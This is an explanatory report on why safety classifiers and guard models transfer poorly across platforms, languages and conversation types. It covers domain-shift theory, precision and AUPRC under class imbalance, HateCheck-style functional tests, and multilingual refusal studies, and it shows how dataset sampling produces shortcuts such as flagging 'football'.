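# Why safety classifiers transfer poorly across platforms, languages and dialogue settings

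## What safety classifiers do, and what it means for their setting to change

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Websites use these classifiers to hold back abusive comments, and chatbot companies use them to stop dangerous requests and answers. What counts as harmful depends on the purpose, and can range from insults and threats to instructions for building a weapon. Classifiers learn to tell harmful text from harmless text using labelled examples. They tend to do well on new examples of the same kind, but usually do worse on text from another platform, in another language or in another type of conversation. Researchers call the setting that supplied the training examples the source, and the setting where the classifier is used the target.

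### From a text to an action

When a reader submits the comment "Only a moron would believe this" under a news article, the site's software sends it to a classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.86. The site sets a threshold above which a text counts as harmful, and chooses what happens to texts that exceed it. For example, a plugin that the Coral Project wrote for its commenting software warns the writer and rejects the comment if the score exceeds 0.8, unless the site picks another value. The classifier, threshold and action together make up a guardrail. Two sites can use the same classifier in very different guardrails, since one may reject every comment that scores above 0.8 while the other publishes those comments and sends copies to a moderator.

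A chatbot's safety classifier has the same parts, but it can check the user's request, the chatbot's answer, or both. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open model that screens users' requests, lists allowing, blocking, logging, routing and escalating as possible outcomes. Its sequel, *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), describes a model that scores the chatbot's answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one) while the chatbot is still producing it. The model counts the answer as unsafe once a single token scores at least 0.975, or two tokens in a row each score at least 0.70. The first rule catches harmful answers only a few words long, and the second catches answers that gradually become harmful. Once an answer is flagged, the operator still has to choose whether to cut it off, substitute a safe ending, or let it run and send it for review.

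### Toxicity classifiers and guard models

The comment on the news site would go to a toxicity classifier, which is trained on posts or comments people wrote to each other. The best known is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) connects the timing to a run of harassment campaigns and to new legal pressure, such as the German law of that year that required platforms to remove clearly illegal content. The first version worked only in English. It scored a comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic, according to Conversation AI, the research initiative behind it. By February 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day (Jigsaw, 2021), and it later grew to 18 languages.

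Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. This definition is for comment sections and doesn't cover harmful requests that are polite, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Researchers will lose an instrument that hundreds of papers relied on.

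One of its replacements is the guard model, a safety classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that checks a chatbot's prompts and replies. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) set the pattern at Meta with *Llama Guard*. They found comment-moderation tools inadequate because the tools enforced one fixed policy, ran on small models, and didn't distinguish what a user asks from what a chatbot answers. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe. Llama Guard takes in a written list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. It then generates "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as the score.

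The number of guard models grew quickly. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, introduced models that cover 119 languages and dialects and use a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or application. By November 2026, according to Lenin and colleagues, guard models checked both the inputs and the outputs in most production deployments of language models.

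### Where the labels come from

A classifier learns what counts as harmful from its training labels. To produce them, its builders collect a sample of texts, write a guideline that defines harm, and have annotators apply it. Each step affects what the classifier learns to detect. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) tabulates datasets that include Wikipedia comments that crowd-workers rated for toxicity and posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront that experts marked as hate. A classifier trained on either would learn to detect a particular kind of harmful text.

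The annotation guideline may also differ from the definition that the classifier's users read. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation scheme accepted either condition alone. Datasets also differ in how they combine several annotators' opinions into one label. According to TensorFlow's catalogue, the toxicity label in the Civil Comments dataset is the fraction of annotators who called a comment toxic, while the label in a Wikipedia dataset that Jigsaw annotated is the majority vote. If four annotators in ten find a comment toxic, its label is 0.4 under the fractional rule and 0 under the majority rule.

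Guard models have changed who does the labelling more than they have changed the procedure. For Llama Guard, Meta's in-house red team (specialists who attack a system to find its faults) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, three quarters of which were used for training. Qwen3Guard assembled over 1.19 million samples, many of them synthetic, and had several Qwen models vote on the unlabelled ones, using a small human-labelled set as the reference.

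OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) observes that traditional classifiers are never given the written policy. They have to infer it from what the unsafe training examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. A feature that separates the two groups only by accident works just as well in training as one that reflects the policy. OpenAI's alternative takes the operator's policy as an input each time it runs, which should help when the policy changes. But OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, so labels remain in use, along with their peculiarities.

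### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a classifier with a fixed threshold sorts 1,000 comments, of which annotators have labelled 100 harmful. The figures are invented.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 80 | 40 |
| Classifier lets it through | 20 | 860 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are harmful, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful comments that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Raising the threshold generally increases precision and lowers recall. Which matters more depends on what happens after a comment is flagged. In domains such as biology, for example, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers with high recall, and a slower reasoning model reviews what they flag.

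F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.73. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. The same formula gives 0.97 for the harmless class. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, here 0.85, and it gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. Accuracy gives the rare class less weight, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be right about 900 of the 1,000 comments and have an accuracy of 90%, even though its F1 on the harmful class would be zero and its macro-F1 would be 0.47. All these figures are for a single threshold, whereas the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises performance across all thresholds.

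Such numbers usually come from testing the classifier on a part of the labelled data set aside for that purpose. As Yin and Zubiaga note, this assumes that the training data, the test data and all future cases come from the same distribution. When that assumption fails, the general term is domain shift.

### Three ways a setting can change

Write x for a text and y for its label. A setting is then a joint distribution, which factors into two parts:

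P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x) describes which texts appear in a setting and how often. P(y | x) is the probability that the setting's annotators, applying its rules, give text x the label y.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on comments from a newspaper's site might be used to screen the chat of an online game. "Uninstall, you trash healer" hardly ever appears under a newspaper article. Moderators in both places would agree that it is an insult, but the classifier's training data contains few insults in that form. Most of the theory addresses this case. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes the classical remedy, importance sampling, which gives more weight to training examples that are more common in the target than in the source. This requires the two settings to overlap, however,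 and weighting cannot add game slang that the newspaper's data never contained.

Prior shift is a change in P(y), the share of harmful texts. In its pure form, P(x | y) stays fixed, so harmful posts look like the old harmful posts and harmless ones like the old harmless ones. For example, if a gardening forum bans a gang of trolls, the harmful share of its posts might drop from 10% to 1%. Under a pure prior shift, the classifier in the table still catches 80% of the abuse and still flags 40 in every 900 harmless posts. But among 10,000 posts it now flags 80 harmful ones and 440 harmless ones, so its precision falls from 0.67 to 0.15 even though the model hasn't changed. The proportions of safe and unsafe examples in the training data also affect how a model classifies texts. In preliminary experiments for the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, doubling the share of safe examples made the model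 more permissive, and some borderline texts moved from unsafe to safe.

Concept shift changes P(y | x), so the correct label for the same text can differ between settings. "You ugly bastard, I've missed you" is a greeting on a football supporters' forum, but the moderators of a school's message board would delete it. A classifier that perfectly reproduces the supporters' judgement would mislabel the message at the school.

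Terms vary between authors. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses "label shift" for what this report calls prior shift, and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, calls a change in the labelling rule "posterior drift". In practice, the three kinds of shift tend to occur together. A new platform, for example, brings new slang, a different amount of abuse and different house rules. The shifts are still worth distinguishing because they leave different evidence. An operator can detect a change in P(x) by comparing unlabelled text from the two settings, but a change in P(y | x) may be undetectable without labels from the target.

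### A ceiling on the target error

How bad can the loss get? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard answer. Let h be a classifier from some family H, for instance all the settings of one neural network's weights. Write ε_S(h) for its error in the source, meaning the share of texts on which it disagrees with the source's labels, and ε_T(h) for its error in the target. Then

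ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The target error is at most the sum of the source error, half the divergence between the two sets of texts, and λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H can reach on both settings.

The divergence d(S, T) compares how often two classifiers in H disagree with each other on source texts and on target texts. It is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair in H produces. If the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 5% of source texts and 25% of target texts, d is 0.4 and contributes 0.2 to the bound. Because d doesn't depend on labels, it can in principle be estimated from unlabelled samples, though this adds an extra term that shrinks as the samples grow. A related, simpler divergence comes from training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. The more accurate that classifier is, the larger the divergence.

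To prove the bound, let h\* be the classifier that attains λ. The target error of h is at most that of h\* plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. By the definition of d, this rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d plus the source and target errors of h\*, which sum to λ.

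Conflicting labels increase λ. Suppose that 10% of the texts in both settings are rough greetings like the one above, harmless by the source's rules and harmful by the target's. A single classifier will mislabel each of them in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 0.10. This is true even if the two settings contain identical texts and the divergence is zero. More source data does not help, and neither does any method that makes target texts resemble source texts, since they already do.

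Such methods are still popular. They train a network to turn texts into internal representations that look the same for source and target, which shrinks d. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example where this backfires. The source consists of numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 for those above −½. The target consists of numbers between 1 and 2, with label 1 for those below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both, so λ is zero. Shifting the source up by one and the target down by one makes them look exactly alike, since both now cover the stretch from 0 to 1. But the source gives label 1 to the upper half, and the target gives it to the lower half. Every rule is now wrong about each point in exactly one of the two settings, so its two errors sum to 1, and λ has risen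 from zero to one. The alignment created this conflict by discarding the information that distinguished the two settings.

Aligning the representations of two settings also causes errors when the settings contain different shares of harmful text. If the representations match perfectly, a classifier must flag the same fraction of texts in both settings. If it makes no mistakes in a source that is 30% harmful, it flags 30% of a target that is 5% harmful, so it mislabels at least a quarter of all target texts. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* gives a general lower bound of this kind for any algorithm.

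Ben-David and colleagues expected the difference between labelling rules to be small in practice. Their opening example is a spam filter that moves to a new user, which assumes that people broadly agree about what spam is. That assumption is much less safe for moderation, and how far it fails has to be measured.

The bound is also only an upper limit. With a source error of 0.06, half a divergence of 0.10 and a λ of 0.04, it guarantees a target error of no more than 0.20, but the actual error might be 0.07. For a very flexible family of classifiers and two sets of texts with little in common, half the divergence alone can approach 1, which makes the bound uninformative even though the classifier may transfer well. The bound also applies to the overall error rate, so on a platform where 1% of posts are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing has a target error of just 0.01 despite missing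 every harmful post. Estimating λ requires labels from the target, and an operator who has enough of them can measure the target error directly.

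## How the loss of accuracy is measured

To measure how much accuracy a classifier lost in the transfer, an operator needs a baseline to compare with its error in the target. Using the classifier's score in the source, the obvious baseline, can badly overstate or understate the loss caused by the transfer.

### Training in one setting and testing in another

Researchers who study transfer usually collect several labelled datasets, train one classifier on each, and test every classifier on every dataset. The scores form a matrix with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. Diagonal scores are for classifiers tested on data from the same source as their training data, and the rest are for transferred classifiers. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, built such a matrix for hate speech in 14 languages. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the language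 model LLaMA-3-8B on each language and tested each copy on all 14, which gave 196 macro-F1 scores.

The copy trained on English scores 96 out of 100 on English and 69 on German, a fall of 27 points. But the copy trained on German scores only 90 on German, so the English-trained copy could be expected to score about 90 there if it transferred perfectly. Failed transfer therefore accounts for 21 of the 27 points, and the harder German test accounts for the other 6.

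Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, turned this reasoning into a formula. Write SS for the source score of a source-trained model, ST for its score on the target, and TT for the in-domain baseline, which is the target score of a model trained on target data. Then

SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT)

The left side is the source drop, here 27. The first term on the right is the target drop, 21, and the second is the difference in difficulty, 6. The source drop can make two equally good transfers look unequal. The English-trained model scores 78 on French and 74 on Spanish, where the baselines are 94 and 90. Its target drop is therefore 16 in both languages, but its source drops are 18 and 22.

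The source drop can even have the wrong sign. In a thought experiment by Calderon and colleagues, a model scores 90 on its source data and 75 on a target where a model trained for that target scores 70. The source drop is 15 points, although the transferred model is 5 points better than the one trained for the target. Conversely, a model that moves from a hard source to an easy target might rise from 70 to 85 and still be 5 points below the target's baseline of 90. The team then measured more than 14,000 shifts in seven language tasks, none of them content moderation, and found that a harder target often explained a large source drop. Averaged over a full matrix of sources and targets, the source drop equals the drop from the target baseline, because each in-domain score enters both averages equally often. The distinction matters when an operator has to decide about a particular source and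 target.

The in-domain baseline requires enough labelled target data to train a model, which an operator may not have. It also depends on the size and quality of that dataset. Bokaei and colleagues found that models trained on Arabic or Indonesian beat the Persian-trained model on Persian, but the study had about 9,000 training examples for each of those two languages and only 2,060 for Persian. A larger Persian dataset might have reversed the result. Similarly, the 6 points in the German example could be partly due to noisier German labels as well as harder German posts.

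Researchers also can't tell from the target drop what caused it. The 14 datasets came from different teams with their own annotators and guidelines, so the 21-point drop may be due partly to unfamiliar words and partly to different ideas of what counts as hate. To find out which mistakes a classifier makes, researchers need test items chosen for that purpose.

### Functional tests

A functional test is a set of short texts that check a single ability, such as telling a threat from a quotation of one. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea from software engineering for *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work against online hate, reviewed earlier research, and chose 29 abilities to test. Eighteen of the tests each contain one kind of hateful text, such as slurs, threats or deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble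 hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants". Most of the 3,728 texts come from templates with a slot for the group, so researchers can replace "women" with "Muslims" without changing anything else.

A BERT model (a small language model) fine-tuned on labelled tweets had a macro-F1 of 70.8 on held-out tweets from the same dataset. On HateCheck, it correctly classified only 12.8% of negated sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die", where guessing would get half right. Perspective API was over 95% accurate on 11 of HateCheck's 18 tests of hateful content, but it correctly classified only 3.8% of the negated sentences and 15.6% of the texts that quote hate to condemn it. Both tools evidently reacted to hateful phrases without sufficiently considering the words around them. Testing on held-out data can easily fail to reveal this, because that data has the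 same gaps as the training data.

The templates also show that classifiers protect some groups less well than others. The BERT model correctly classified 34.9% of the template cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the six other groups. A second BERT model, trained on different tweets, did worst on cases about disabled people, classifying 37.1% correctly, compared with 71.0% for the first model. Since the two models share an architecture, the difference probably comes from their training data.

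Good results on HateCheck are less informative than bad ones because, as Röttger and colleagues explain, passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one specific weakness. The overall score doesn't predict performance on any real platform, since 68.8% of the cases are hateful, a much higher share than on real platforms. Calderon and colleagues found that purpose-built test sets tend to exaggerate the losses that occur under natural shifts. HateCheck also leaves out humour, because whether a joke is hateful depends on values that differ between people. It includes only cases with a clear label, which makes mistakes easy to interpret but means that the suite can't detect concept shift.

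In *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to ten languages and 36,582 cases. They tested a multilingual model that they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, and its macro-F1 ranged from 71.5 in Mandarin to 58.1 in Hindi. F1 on the hateful cases stayed between 76 and 84 in all ten languages, while F1 on the harmless ones fell from 61 in Mandarin to below 40 in Hindi and Arabic. In those two languages, the model's main problem is therefore flagging harmless texts, which a single matrix entry would not show. The comparison between languages is approximate because native speakers adapted the English cases freely to make them realistic, so a Hindi case may be harder than its Mandarin counterpart.

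Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built *SEAHateCheck* from 655 shared English templates. Language models drafted translations into Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and two native speakers per language edited them. Local experts consulted national laws to choose the groups to cover, so the Thai suite includes vulnerable workers and the Vietnamese one includes people living with HIV. Three annotators reviewed each of 16,415 cases, and the team kept the 13,579 where all three agreed and none found fault with the wording. The suite has no dedicated cases that mix two languages in one sentence, although people in the region often write that way.

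Fine-tuning on data in the target language did not always improve a model's score. Pangea, a multilingual model whose original training did not include Tagalog, had an F1 of 53.8 on the Tagalog cases, and fine-tuning on labelled social media posts raised it to 67.8. The same kind of fine-tuning lowered another model, Ministral, from 66.5 to 56.5 on Indonesian. Ng and colleagues suspect that the uneven mix of hateful and harmless posts in the Indonesian training data caused the drop.

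### Translated and natively written tests

To compare a classifier's accuracy across languages, evaluators can test it on translations of the same texts. Every language then gets the same items, so the topics, the types of harm and the share of harmful texts cannot explain a difference in scores. The remaining explanations are that the classifier handles the second language worse or that the translation changed the text. An insult that is translated mildly, for example, may no longer deserve its original label, and evaluators who copy the English label will count a correct answer as a mistake.

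Translated tests also leave out harms that are missing from the English originals. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that translated English benchmarks represent culturally rooted harms poorly. Items originally written in the target language, such as the native-language prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench, can cover local slurs, politics and taboos. But they have no English counterparts, so a low score on them could come from the language, the subject or the difficulty of the items.

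Some benchmarks combine the two approaches. LinguaSafe covers 12 languages with translated prompts, natively written prompts, and "transcreated" prompts, which writers adapt to local circumstances. An evaluator who reports the three groups separately can see whether a classifier loses accuracy mainly on local content. A gap between the groups might also arise because one set of writers produced harder prompts.

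### Scores that move with the share of harmful texts

Test sets from different platforms or languages rarely contain the same share of harmful texts, and many common scores change with that share. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Its macro-F1 is 0.90 on a test set that is half harmful and 0.71 on one that is 5% harmful, even though its error rates for harmful and harmless texts are the same on both. Smaller differences in the share of harmful texts can change the score much less. In the study by Bokaei and colleagues, hate makes up 30% of the Urdu test set and 62.5% of the Spanish one, and the same classifier would score within 0.02 of 0.90 at both proportions.

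AUPRC is much more sensitive to the share of harmful texts in the test set, π. It is the area under the curve drawn by lowering the threshold step by step from 1 to 0 and plotting precision against recall at each step. A perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that assigns scores at random flags harmful and harmless texts at the same rate, so its precision is about π at any threshold. Its curve is therefore a flat line at height π, and the area under it is also π. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) gives the same baseline.

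A random classifier would thus have an AUPRC of about 0.69 on HateCheck. On the tweet dataset used for the first BERT model, where 5.8% of tweets are hateful, it would have about 0.06. An AUPRC of 0.60 would therefore be worse than chance on HateCheck but ten times the chance level on the tweets. Differences in AUPRC between the two test sets would reflect their shares of hateful examples more than how well the classifiers transfer.

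The dependence can be written out. If a classifier has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless texts, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Under a pure prior shift, r and f stay the same, so *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends estimating them from a test set and recalculating the precision-recall curve for the π of interest. The areas under the source and target curves become comparable when both curves use the same π. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) discusses a similar correction, in which precision is always calculated for one standard ratio of classes.

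Another option is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots r against f, and a random classifier scores 0.5 whatever the share of harmful texts. Many researchers prefer AUPRC when harmful texts are rare, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that it isn't better in general. They also show that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements for subpopulations with more positive labels. On a test set that pools several languages, AUPRC could reward a developer for improving performance in the language with the most labelled hate, even if performance in the others doesn't improve.

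### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

Even when the prompts are the same in every language, an overall failure rate can combine several causes. The model may be weak everywhere, it may be weak in one language, or a few prompts may have changed in translation. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. They tested whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, so their results don't directly measure the performance of safety classifiers, though the method could be adapted to them.

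The team tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a collection of 315 prompts in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. Each configuration was a chatbot model with particular settings for how randomly it picks its words. Every configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, which gave about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and the team reduced each grade to safe or unsafe. On a sample of 300 responses, two human evaluators agreed with these labels 93% and 97% of the time.

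The simplest item response model covers a single language and gives the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i as σ(θ_j − β_i). Here θ_j is the model's robustness, β_i is the prompt's hardness, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If robustness equals hardness, the probability is one half. Zhang and colleagues multiply the difference by a factor α_i, which is large for prompts that separate robust models sharply from weak ones. They then add three terms for the language L:

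P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

- δ_jL is how much more or less robust model j is in language L than in English.
- γ_L is the extra difficulty of language L for all prompts and models.
- τ_iL is the extra difficulty of prompt i in language L beyond that general effect. This is the prompt-specific gap.

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. In an invented example with α = 2, θ = 1.5 and β = 0, the tested model is safe in English with probability σ(3), or 95%. In another language, with δ = −0.2, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, the bracket shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5 and the probability falls to σ(1), or 73%. A raw failure rate would show only this 22-point fall, while the statistical model attributes half of the change in the bracket to this one prompt.

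The data alone cannot determine these numbers, because adding 0.1 to γ_L and subtracting 0.1 from every τ_iL leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The usual solution is to find anchors, items that are about equally hard for every group, and measure the rest against them. Zhang and colleagues first discarded prompts for which nearly all or almost none of the responses were safe. They then compared each remaining prompt's results in English with its results in each other language, chose the 40 prompts with the smallest average differences as anchors, and held τ close to zero for these. For the other prompts, they assumed that most gaps are small and a few may be large. Anchors cannot separate γ_L from δ_jL, however, because adding the same amount to γ_L and to every model's δ_jL also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the statistical assumptions about typical values separate these two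 terms.

The 40 prompts chosen as anchors are meant to have no gap, but some can have one. The team tested for this by simulating data with known gaps. When half of all prompts had a gap and the gaps went equally in both directions, about 4% of the anchors had one. When all the gaps made prompts harder, 60% of the anchors had one, which is worse than picking at random. With a mix modelled on the real data, 27% did. The estimates are therefore least trustworthy if translation tends to shift the difficulty of prompts in one direction.

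Twenty-two of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok and all 4 DeepSeek configurations, contrary to the common expectation that chatbots are safest in English. Many of these are the same model with different settings, but when only one setting per model is counted, 6 of 16 models still failed most often in English. So did 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts. Incomprehension explains little of this pattern, since only 2.2% of responses in the Grok family suggested that the model had not understood the language.

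Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gap, but a few bad translations had large gaps. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found notable problems in 11%. The worst translations had a mean gap of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the good ones. The speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and judged that 12 involved a concept foreign to the culture or had become less threatening, but this is a small sample from three languages.

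An evaluator could apply the same formula to guard models by replacing "safe response" with "correct verdict". The test would then also need harmless prompts, because in this study a chatbot that refused everything would look perfectly robust. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the study's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless.

### Leaked test items and tools that change

A test measures transfer only if the classifier hasn't already learned the answers, because memorised answers would look like successful transfer. HateCheck's cases and labels are public on GitHub, so they may end up in training data collected from the web. Templates increase the risk, since a model that has seen one version of a sentence may recognise the others. The same could happen with SEAHateCheck, whose translations share their English originals with HateCheck. Röttger and colleagues suggest "live" datasets that grow over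 time to keep up with changing language. New items would also be harder to memorise, but scores from different months would be harder to compare because they would come from different tests.

Leakage can also occur through labels. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers using Perspective API's scores to label training data and then judging the resulting models by how well they agreed with Perspective API. A model that had copied the tool's mistakes would have them counted as correct.

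The measuring tool can also change between two measurements. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 140 used Perspective API to study online discussions, filter training data or evaluate language models. Jigsaw retrained it repeatedly without version numbers or a public list of changes. The survey reports that researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of texts for testing language models, with a later version. About 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. A team that tested Perspective API on one platform before such an update and on another afterwards could have mistaken the effect of the update for domain shift.

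Comparisons at a single moment can also be unreliable. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that Perspective API gives German text significantly higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. If a study used those scores to compare German speakers with others, part of the difference it measured would come from the tool.

Once Perspective API shuts down, nobody will be able to repeat these measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare new classifiers with Perspective on those texts, but they will not be able to test Perspective on a new platform or language. Measurements of OpenAI's moderation service could also become impossible to repeat, because developers call it under a name ending in "latest" and the model behind that name may change. For new projects, Hartmann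 and colleagues recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, which other researchers can run again years later.

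## From one platform to another: what classifiers learn from the way posts were collected

A classifier trained on one dataset of social media posts can lose 20 to 40 points of macro-F1 on another, even when both contain only English tweets. The way researchers found and labelled the posts seems to explain more of this loss than the change of platform does.

### Why researchers search for harmful posts

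*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At those rates, annotators would have to read 33 to 1,000 random tweets to find one that is abusive. Dataset builders therefore look where abuse is common. Some take a random sample and add posts from likely offenders, such as users Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Wiegand and colleagues call this boosted random sampling. Others search for keywords, pages or topics that attract abuse, which is known as topic sampling. Yin and Zubiaga also list teams that followed known haters or their potential victims.

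These methods produce datasets with far more abuse than the platforms they come from. In the six datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared, between 9.6% and 58.1% of the posts are abusive. The methods also change which words go together with abuse. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word w is associated with it:

PMI(w, abuse) = log [P(abuse | w) / P(abuse)]

The PMI is zero if posts containing w are abusive as often as posts in general, and positive if they are abusive more often. An insult should have a high PMI on any platform, but a harmless word can too, if the search finds abusive posts that contain it and misses the many harmless ones.

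Strictly speaking, this is covariate shift, because the search changes which texts appear, not which label a text deserves. But for a classifier that relies on single words rather than the whole text, the best guess about a post containing "football" differs between the dataset and the platform, even though all the annotators would agree on every post's label.

### Football, prolific authors and identity words

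The clearest example is a Twitter dataset that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016, which became the most widely used dataset for abusive language. Their search terms brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse, as measured by pointwise mutual information. In a Twitter dataset built by boosted random sampling, the top ten are nearly all swear words, slurs and insults.

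Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple text classifier, FastText, on the Waseem dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% of the 500 were, so at least 13 of every 14 flags were wrong.

A classifier that relies on the same shortcut also scores well in the usual test on held-out data. FastText had an F1 of 80.5 when Wiegand and colleagues trained and tested it on different parts of the Waseem dataset. When they deleted 25 topic words such as "football", the score fell to 74.7. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3, because even these terms helped predict the label. For example, "WomenAgainstFeminism" appeared mostly in abusive tweets and "gamergate" mostly in harmless ones. The lower scores are probably still too high, since the team looked for topic words only among the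 100 words most strongly associated with abuse.

A classifier can also learn to recognise authors. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the Waseem dataset, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A random split puts tweets by the same people into both the training and the test data, so a classifier can do well by recognising their style or favourite subjects. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete examined two models with reported state-of-the-art results on this dataset. According to Yin and Zubiaga, both models had overfitted to the prolific authors and lost around 30 points of macro-F1 on another set of tweets.

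Part of that loss appeared only because the original evaluations had overstated the models' accuracy. One model's developers extracted features from the training and test data together. The other model's developers duplicated examples of the rare class before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets.

Words for groups of people can also become shortcuts. In one of the six datasets, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" occur in abusive posts, although only 14.3% of all its posts are abusive. As Yin and Zubiaga recount, Dixon and colleagues measured this kind of bias in 2018 in a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. They built artificial test sentences in which each identity word appeared equally often in toxic and harmless examples, so the word itself gave no clue to toxicity. The test showed that words such as "gay" triggered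 false alarms. A classifier with this fault would be especially harmful on a platform where gay people talk about their own lives, since the word would be common there and rarely abusive.

### Testing on other researchers' datasets

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) compared published models on one set of Wikipedia comments and three sets of tweets. When they retrained four types of model on each dataset, all four did about equally well. On the Waseem tweets, for example, macro-F1 ranged from 0.78 to 0.83. But when they tested the models as originally trained on the other datasets, no score exceeded 0.51. They concluded that the choice of model mattered less than the data and the labels.

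Some of these scores are low enough to suggest that the models failed. Models trained on tweets scored between 0.11 and 0.23 on the Wikipedia comments, of which about 12% are personal attacks. A classifier that flagged every comment would score about 0.10. The comments were also much longer than the tweets used for training, averaging 84 words compared with 20.

BERT did better, but not reliably. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, fine-tuned it on four sets of English tweets and tested each model on all four. Yin and Zubiaga's review reports that macro-F1 fell by 2 to 30 points, but the paper's results table shows drops of 2 to 41 points from the in-domain baselines.

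The 41-point loss occurred when the model trained on the Waseem tweets was tested on a dataset of hate speech and offensive language. It scored 53, while a model trained on that dataset scored 94. Swamy and colleagues could download only 17 of the original 1,972 racist tweets because most had disappeared from Twitter. Their model had learned almost entirely from sexist tweets, so it was poorly prepared for a test full of other kinds of abuse. At the other extreme, a model trained on the offensive-language dataset scored 92 on a third set of tweets, where a model trained on that set scored 93.

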